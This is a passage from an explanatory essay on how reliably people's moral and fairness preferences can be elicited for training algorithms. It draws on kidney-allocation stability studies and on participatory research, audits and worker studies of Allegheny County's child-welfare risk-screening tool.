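All these methods treat a person's answer as settled. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this assumption by asking people the same questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, how many children depended on them and any past violent crimes.

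People could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, on average about two days apart. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated comparison, so it can't fall below 0.5. Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose the same patient eight times has a stability of 0.8, meaning they gave their less common answer 20% of the time. Across the six comparisons, people gave their less common answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient, and less consistent when some features favoured one patient and some the other.

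An earlier, smaller study, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues' *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found much the same. They recruited 30 people for one experiment and 82 for another, and asked them to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. People changed their answers to controversial comparisons about 10–18% of the time. In the larger experiment, they almost never changed their answers to uncontroversial ones. That experiment also asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back on a choice less than 2% of the time, so careless clicks probably explain few of the changes.

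Nobody repeated the child-welfare interviews, so the stability of those answers is unknown. As an illustration, if participants departed from their usual answers 6–20% of the time, about 10 to 34 of the 168 answers on the fixed pairs would be unusual for the person who gave them. A second round of interviews would show more differences than that, because the unusual answer could come in either round. If departures were random and happened 20% of the time, about 54 answers (32%) would differ between the two rounds.

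The true figures could be higher or lower, because the kidney survey forced a choice between two patients, while the interviews offered five answers and plenty of time to think aloud. Changes would probably cluster in the contested pairs, and the unanimous answer on pair 6 would probably hold. In pair 14, if one person switched from the boy to equal priority, the plurality vote would go from five to four for the boy to five to four for equal priority, but the Borda result would stay the same.

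### Changes in how people decide

A person can also change how they weigh the features. To measure this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is their agreement beyond what chance would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

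If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. Some of the disagreement must come from the measurement, because 60 answers are not many for estimating eight weights. Even someone who never changed their mind but sometimes answered at random would get a somewhat different model each time.

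The researchers divided people at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features and concentrated on them more over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features but narrowed them at a similar rate |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in their weights |
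| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed their weights considerably |

The people in the last row were the hardest to predict. Reward models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the people in the first row. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only five points, but it was less accurate for all four groups. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse with time after training.

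Some of these errors can occur even when the software has understood the person. If a person departs at random from their usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their views will mispredict about 20% of their answers. An error rate that rises over time is better evidence that the person's views have changed, since random variation alone would produce the same error rate in every session.

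### Noise, learning or construction

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise. People were less stable when a comparison was hard for them, when they used more features and, less clearly, when they took longer to answer. But random noise would also produce the first pattern, because even someone with fixed values would be least consistent on the hardest comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person whose rewards for two patients differ by 3 picks the lower-ranked one about 5% of the time, compared with about 38% when the rewards differ by 0.5.

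Response stability can't distinguish wavering from a change of mind either. Suppose two people each answer the same question ten times. One chooses patient A seven times and then patient B three times. The other also chooses B three times, but at scattered points. Both have a stability of 0.7, although the first seems to have changed their mind and the second seems unsure.

Even a lasting change can have more than one explanation. Many participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers. But they may also have grown tired of reading eight features per patient, which would make the earlier answers better. Existing training methods can give recent answers more weight or limit the influence of noisy ones, but the developer has to know why the answers changed to choose between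 them.

Both explanations assume that people have a preference for the researcher to find, or are moving toward one. Some psychologists have long doubted this. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a gamble with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first gamble but asked a higher price for the second. If they had been consulting a fixed value for each gamble, they would have ranked the gambles the same way whether choosing or pricing. Slovic later described such findings as the construction of preference, meaning that people work out what they prefer when asked, and that the form of the question affects the result.

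Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* contrasts the view that people have a ready answer to almost any question about their values with the view that they hold only a few basic values and must derive the rest. If the first view is right, an interviewer should ask clearly and not interfere. If the second is right, people need help thinking through an unfamiliar question, and the interviewer may learn very little from a quick answer.

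Few people have a ready opinion on whether error rates should be equal for infants and adolescents, so the child-welfare questions seem to belong with Fischhoff's second view. An answer constructed during an interview can still deserve weight. Jurors have no opinion about a case before the trial, and people accept their verdict because of how they reached it. Similarly, a fairness judgment might count because the participant understood the rule, heard the objections and had time to reconsider. But a developer could no longer describe the reward as measuring values people already held, and would have to defend the procedure that produced the judgments.

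### What people say as they decide

Choices alone rarely show which kind of change occurred. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, therefore interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Participants first said which features of a patient should matter, then explained their decisions on three pairs of patients. The first pair set two features that the participant cared about against each other. The other two came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, in which many people had changed their answers.

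Four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while they were explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but when comparing two patients, began to treat working hours as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. The explanation makes the change look more like learning, because the person had connected working hours to something they already cared about. In a survey, the same change would look like an inconsistency.

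Other participants were unsure for reasons that a survey would also miss. One tried to award points to each patient, found them equal and struggled to choose. Several wanted more information and thought it might change their decision. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who lack a fact may make different assumptions about it at different times, and so change their answers without changing their values. The same could happen with the child-welfare cards. The remedy would be to put the missing fact on the card, because an average of more answers would still be based on guesses.

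Interviewees also gave different reasons for the same preference. Some favoured patients who had waited longer because they thought those patients needed treatment more urgently, some because those patients had suffered longer, and others because they believed in taking turns. If a new treatment made waiting less dangerous, the people concerned with urgency might change their answers, while those who believed in taking turns would have no reason to. A reward model trained only on the original choices would not distinguish between these reasons.

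Half of the participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules to weigh features. Some cared whether a patient had children, but not whether the patient had one or two. Some counted waiting time only after about five years, having learned at the start of the interview that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A model that gives each year on the list the same weight, like those fitted to people's choices in *WeBuildAI*, would misrepresent these participants when voting on their behalf.

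Explanations also have weaknesses. Most participants said weighing features came closest to how they decided, but they could give only rough weights. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Asking for reasons can change an answer, whether the interviewer is a person or a language model. Two of the four people who changed their minds did so when asked why a patient's dependents mattered. Each person gave only one interview, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted.

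A researcher repeating the child-welfare study could combine the two approaches with little extra work. Participants would judge pairs 1, 11 and 14 again at the end of the interview and once more two weeks later, with the cards in a different order and no reminder of their earlier answers. Anyone whose answers differed would then see them side by side and say which one they stood by and why. They could mention anything they had learned between answers or any missing detail they had filled in by guessing. If someone endorsed neither answer, the researcher could record that instead of forcing a choice.

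## Objections to the system itself, and who was not asked

Someone who endorses neither answer may think that a county shouldn't score families at all, or that an agency with the power to take children away shouldn't hold the score. Comparisons of outputs cannot convey these objections, because they reveal only the difference between two rewards. Suppose one person thinks every label harms the family that gets it, and gives each output a reward that is lower by the same amount than the reward given by someone who welcomes the tool. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same answers from both people.

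A developer could add "use no score" to the options and learn how often people prefer it. But the county or the state would have to act on that preference, because a screening model only scores the calls it receives. The twelve participants in 2021 were students and parents with no known history of being reported to the county, so most of the evidence on such objections comes from people closer to the system.

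### What families and workers said

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families involved in the child-welfare system, agency employees and service providers. They found general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's discomfort with algorithms, and they recommended greater transparency and better communication. Two of the researchers had helped build the AFST.

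Slides by one of the researchers, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), suggest that better communication may not be enough. The slides report that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But participants saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one-in-five chance of losing their child to foster care, and they wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. The agency could choose the same mothers in each version of the offer, so a fairness rule about who gets selected would not distinguish between the versions.

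The slides also list four kinds of justice from research on organisations. Distributive justice concerns outcomes, procedural justice concerns the process behind them, informational justice concerns the explanations people receive, and interpersonal justice concerns whether officials treat people with dignity. The group rules and pairwise judgments in the 2021 interviews mostly concern distributive justice, but a mother who objects to hearing a statistic about her child is not complaining about an outcome.

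In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents who had been through the system, and 20 had worked for a child-welfare agency or studied child social work, with some people in both groups. Most were Black or Latina women in New York or California.

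Each workshop began with 10 minutes on how predictive tools work. Participants then spent an hour discussing an ideal system for protecting children and the pros and cons of the tools, and 20 minutes proposing changes. Two of the three discussion questions did not mention prediction, so participants could give answers unrelated to it.

Of the 32 people who answered a survey question on whether current tools would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, eight were neutral and five agreed. One person trusted child-welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and 26 did not. Participants answered nearly the same survey before and after the workshop, and their views did not change significantly, so the discussion probably did little to produce the opposition.

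Parents and workers said that agencies punish families instead of supporting them, and they expected the tools to bring more families under surveillance. After one mother called a domestic violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and removed her child. Workers feared that managers would blame them if they disagreed with a score and something went wrong. A private agency's director argued that if a family has six earlier cases, the system has failed to help it six times, and that the cases are not evidence about the parents. By contrast, eleven of the twelve participants in 2021 put the family with more earlier referrals first.

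Some of the workshops' proposals would change the model's inputs, such as leaving out postcodes and demographic data, and a developer could follow them as a form of unawareness. Most of the others would need somebody other than the model's developer to act:

| What participants proposed | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Give money directly to families | Public spending |
| Use the data to evaluate agencies, workers and reporters | Whom the tool assesses |
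| Advise people who must report suspicions when not to report | Where in the process the tool operates |
| Train and pay workers better, and give them fewer cases | The agency as an employer |
| Give affected families more control over policy and technology | Who decides |
| Abolish the child-welfare system | The law |

People disagreed in unexpected ways about whether to abolish the child-welfare system. The four participants in one workshop, all workers, agreed that abolition would be best, while several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it. One parent wanted to reform the system but abolish the tools, and two of the workers wanted the reverse.

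These workshops cannot show how common such views are. The researchers recruited thirteen people through an organisation for affected parents that also trains parent advocates, and the rest through their own contacts and referrals. This probably favoured people with strong opinions. Stapleton and colleagues also take a side, concluding that agencies should not use predictive tools. But the agreement between parents and caseworkers is notable because the two groups often meet as opponents.

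Caseworkers can also define fairness in ways that don't fit the usual rules. Ahn, Putnam-Hornstein and McCroskey (2023), in *Qualitative Exploration of Decision-Making Experiences Among Child Welfare Workers*, ran focus groups with ten workers from one California organisation, all with at least six months' experience there. The workers defined fairness as "promoting equitable outcomes among children and families whose circumstances may widely vary". This definition is about what an agency owes to families who differ, whereas individual fairness covers similar families. They also said their decisions drew on a wide range of information that is not in the agency's data systems.

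### What follows a high score

Several workshop participants would have accepted a predictive tool that directed help to families. Allegheny County already has one, Hello Baby, which identifies which families with newborns might benefit most from support. Parents can decline the offer. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares Hello Baby with the AFST. If the AFST wrongly labels a family high-risk, the mistake can contribute to an unjust separation, and if it misses a child in danger, the child may die. Hello Baby's mistakes mostly lead to an unnecessary offer or a missed one, so it can be useful with only moderate accuracy.

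Two models with identical error rates could therefore deserve different verdicts, but someone who judged only their predictions would have no reason to rate them differently. The 2021 interviews were about a tool for screening calls, so the consequence was fixed in advance, although participants did not all interpret "prioritise" the same way.

A voluntary offer doesn't remove every objection. A caseworker told Stapleton and colleagues that the people with the most contact with public services are the ones who get reported constantly, and a parent said that families hide their struggles rather than ask for help. An administrator suggested replacing "high risk" with "high need", but others disliked any label from a predictive tool. Many participants cared mainly about who gave the label and what they did with it.

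More recent research has moved in the direction these participants wanted. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes how human–computer interaction researchers increasingly recommend replacing models that predict families' failings with tools that help workers build on families' strengths. Allegheny County, however, still uses its risk score.

### When people reject all the options

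In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi examined a similar problem in schools, using policy documents and parent interviews from San Francisco. Families there ranked as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as efficiently as possible. The district hoped this would widen access to good schools and make classrooms more diverse. By 2018 the district had voted to redesign the system because schools remained segregated and families were dissatisfied.

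They first argue that other parents and practical limits shape families' school preferences. Parents learned about schools from other parents, and well-off white parents reported that their peers strongly preferred a small set of schools. Families without a car could not realistically choose a school across the city, even if they liked it. A ranking of schools records the result of these influences as if it were simply what each family wanted.

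The available schools were also part of the problem. A council of African American parents wanted the district to create good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children could get a good education without leaving their communities. Parents could not express that demand by ranking the 72 existing schools. Robertson and Salehi also note that the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The failure therefore lay partly in what the algorithm was designed to achieve, and better optimisation would not have fixed it.

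They still think rankings can help build trust when people have roughly equal power and resources, and that families could also express preferences about the system's rules, such as which children get priority. But they warn that relying too heavily on rankings creates "a facade of democracy", in which people seem to take part but have little power to challenge the system.

The child-welfare interviews avoid part of this problem because participants could decline to judge a pair, and the researchers invited them to discuss any discomfort with using an algorithm at all. A parent in San Francisco, by contrast, could object only by leaving a school off the list and could not explain why.

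The difference disappears once a developer turns the answers into constraints, because "not comfortable answering" produces no constraint. The transcript would still contain the objection, but the 2021 method doesn't require anyone with authority over the tool to read and respond to it.

### Choices inside the score

Some of the decisions that matter most to families are made before the model predicts anything. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, led an audit of the AFST. The audit used data that the county supplied on referrals from 2010 to 2014, the weights of several model versions, and three months of live data from 2021. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* treats three design choices as policy decisions.

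The tool gives a household the highest score of any child in it. In the auditors' example, a call concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, and whose siblings, aged ten and 15, score 10 and 18. The screener sees a high-risk label because of the 15-year-old, who is not the subject of the call. Before it had the tool, the county already had a policy of assessing every child in a referral, but the county could still have shown screeners the three scores separately. Under the household rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

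The second choice is to use as much data as possible, including records from juvenile probation and mental-health services. In the county's data, 27% of referrals involving Black households included someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other referrals. The auditors retrained the model without these records and measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later placed in foster care than to one who was not. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, so the model ranked about two fewer pairs in every 1,000 correctly. But among families with such a record, the share labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%.

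The third choice is to count whether someone has *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. Parents cannot change these facts. At least one of the benefits markers applied to 97% of Black households in the data and 80% of others. Removing all the "ever in" features also lowered the AUC to 0.737. For referrals with five or more people, it reduced the racial gap in high-risk labels only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, so most of that gap had other causes.

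These features could still be useful even if they change AUC only slightly, because AUC averages over the whole scale and the county acts mainly at the two ends, where a feature could matter more. But the audit undermines the idea that accuracy alone settled whether to include them. When two models rank children almost equally well but treat some families quite differently, someone has to choose between them for another reason. Participants in the 2021 interviews could say which features they thought important, but they saw one prediction per case and never considered whether a child should be given a sibling's score.

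The auditors analysed a version that the county had replaced by the time they published, but they believed that several of the same choices still shaped its successor.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. According to Ho and Burke of the Associated Press, in *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, the county's spokesman did not answer detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms. DHS has published replies to other critics but seems not to have published a point-by-point reply to this audit.

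The county defended its use of data in general terms. It told the reporters that disability data can help predict outcomes, that parents with disabilities may need additional support, and that the algorithm uses only information social workers can already see. It also said it had removed some variables over time, including welfare benefits and birth records. The developers said by email that their work was transparent and that they published descriptions of the data fields. The auditors had emphasized a footnote that called one statistical cutoff "rather arbitrary". The developers replied that the footnote referred to work done more than five years earlier, when they were exploring over 800 features.

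Responding to a review by two ethicists, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) agreed that it would raise significant ethical issues *not* to use the most accurate measure of risk. The department reports that before the tool, staff were screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. These figures depend on a risk estimate, so they show how often staff decisions differed from the estimate, not which was right in each case. Still, the county has a point that unfair decisions would continue without the score. An objection to the tool is stronger when it comes with an alternative, as many of the workshop objections did.

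### Call screeners and the score together

The score and the people who read it both affect what happens to a family. According to the ACLU's summary of *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), workers' decisions reduced the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children by 11 percentage points, compared with following the algorithm every time. Some screeners believed that the tool gave higher scores to families already known to the system, and disregarded a score if they thought it mainly reflected poverty.

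This can be consistent with the estimate by Rittenhouse and colleagues that the tool's introduction narrowed the racial gap, because people using the tool could do better than either people or the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made before it, while Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool to those of a hypothetical county that never overrode the score.

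For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the county's hotline office twice and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, who thought aloud as they worked. The researchers saw screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions.

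Workers decided whether to trust a score mainly by what the caller alleged and why. A family with many earlier referrals tends to score high, but screeners sometimes concluded that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode it. In another, the score was low, but they screened the call in because of a visiting relative who was not in the model's data. The workers were judging causes, as some of the 2021 participants did when they built stories from the cards, but the workers could also question the caller.

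The workers had to guess how the model produced its scores. Most knew very little about what data it used, partly because the county withheld details to stop staff from manipulating the score. They placed informal bets on what a score would be and discussed surprising ones with colleagues. One wanted to remove a fact from the calculation and see how the score changed. A worker who corrects for a bias they have only guessed at may overcorrect, or correct for a bias that isn't there.

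This matters for anyone who writes people's fairness norms into the model. In the table below, the labels in the first two rows use the ACLU's figures. Everything else is invented, including the assumption that supervisors override 30% of high-risk labels for Black households and 10% for others.

| Situation | Black households investigated after a high-risk label | Other households |
|---|---|---|
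| Labels of 33% and 20%, no overrides | 33% | 20% |
| Same labels, with overrides | 23% | 18% |
| Labels equalised at 25%, same overrides | 17.5% | 22.5% |

In the last row, the model satisfies statistical parity, but the county's decisions do not, because supervisors are still correcting for a gap that no longer exists. They might eventually stop if someone told them about the new model. A developer who wants fair decisions has to measure what the county does after people have seen the score, but the 2021 participants judged only the model's predictions.

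In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, child-protection teams heard the full allegation read aloud before someone, usually the supervisor, looked up each child's score. The agency reported that most of the model's predictive power came from records of the household's earlier contact with child protection. A child with a long history could therefore score high even when the new allegation did not legally amount to abuse or neglect. Hearing the allegation first gave the team a chance to catch such cases.

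### Legitimacy or warning

Participation can make a decision look more acceptable without changing it. One person in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops suspected that the study's real purpose was to help the tools' inventors anticipate objections and resist them. The researchers had told participants that no agency was conducting or funding the study, but the researchers thought the suspicion seemed justified, since most earlier studies were done with agencies or helped develop their tools. One of the researchers, Chouldechova, had also worked on the study by Brown and colleagues alongside two of the AFST's developers.

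The county has used the absence of complaints as a defence. Asked about variables linked to disability, it told reporters that it was "not aware of any concerns" from research groups' past evaluations or from community feedback (Fortune, 2023). That is reassuring only if earlier consultations asked about those variables and reached the people they affect. If a researcher asks parents only whether error rates should be equal, a lack of complaints about mental-health records is not evidence that parents accept their use.

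Even well-meant projects can keep participants away from the decisions. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) quotes someone who worked on the algorithm in one project, who said that colleagues in human–computer interaction talked to participants a lot, but "I hardly got to talk to them at all". The child-welfare interviews would have the same risk if one team held the conversations and another received a spreadsheet of pairwise answers.

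Outside objections have changed or stopped several systems. Parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, blocked an algorithm meant to predict which children might enter the juvenile justice system. According to Ho and Burke, the AFST's developers left out criminal history and postcodes in Los Angeles because of community concerns about racial bias, but kept both in Pittsburgh. Oregon dropped a tool modelled on Allegheny's in 2022 over equity concerns. Allegheny County added the type of allegation to the AFST in 2018 because its own call screeners wanted it.

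Such objections may be the only warning designers get. Ho and Burke describe a couple with disabilities who were fighting to regain custody of their daughter and suspected that the tool had singled them out. They could not challenge their score because officials would not say whether they had one or what it was. A family in that position cannot report an error, and a court's decision to remove the child counts in the data as a correct prediction. Unless someone asks such families what happened, the model will appear from the records to have worked.

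Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that working independently of any agency let them ask whether the tools should exist, but meant that no agency had to listen. Researchers who work with an agency may have more influence over a design, within limits that the agency sets. Either kind of study would be more than a formality if the agency announced beforehand which decisions were still open, including whether to use the tool, and afterwards published what it changed and why it rejected other suggestions.

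Some groups also claim a collective say, which interviews with individuals can't provide. Barmomanesh (2025), in *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, trained child-welfare models on New Zealand data with constraints on the gaps in error rates between Māori and other children, and found it difficult to balance accuracy with fairness. The thesis also discusses consultation with Māori and the use of data about their families, in a chapter on obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. A model can have equal error rates across groups even if a community never agreed to that use of its data.

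### Including the families themselves

For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues excluded parents who had dealt with the county's child-welfare system. An interview could make a mother relive the loss of a child. She might reveal something that affects an open case, or fear that refusing to take part would count against her. Synthetic case files don't remove these risks, because an invented family can closely resemble her own.

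But leaving these parents out is an ethical problem too. They know what an investigation is like and what a false positive does to a family, and they bear the consequences if the resulting criteria are wrong. Someone who has never had a caseworker search their kitchen cupboards may consider an unneeded visit a minor inconvenience.

To reduce the risks, Stapleton and colleagues consulted affected parents and specialists while designing the study, and held two workshops for affected parents only, so that nobody had to speak in front of a caseworker. Leaders of the parents' organisation helped run those two workshops. The researchers asked whether people had ever been investigated but did not ask for their stories, and they removed names from what they published. Their independence from any agency presumably helped too. Kawakami and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem with the county's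 employees, so they reported the workers' backgrounds only as totals and left even the code names off some sensitive quotations.

A researcher could adapt the child-welfare interviews in the same way. Parents could begin by saying whether the county should use a score at all, then judge the pairs with an advocate present, skipping any card that too closely resembled their own experience. The researcher would need to tell them at the outset about any limits to confidentiality, such as a legal duty to report a child in danger.

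Children's views are still largely missing. Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, and only one of their participants identified as a former foster youth. Parents and children often want the same thing, but a child the county failed to protect may see a missed case very differently from a parent it wrongly investigated. Adults who grew up in care, or who think someone should have intervened when they were children, could speak to both missed cases and wrongful investigations without the risks of interviewing a child.
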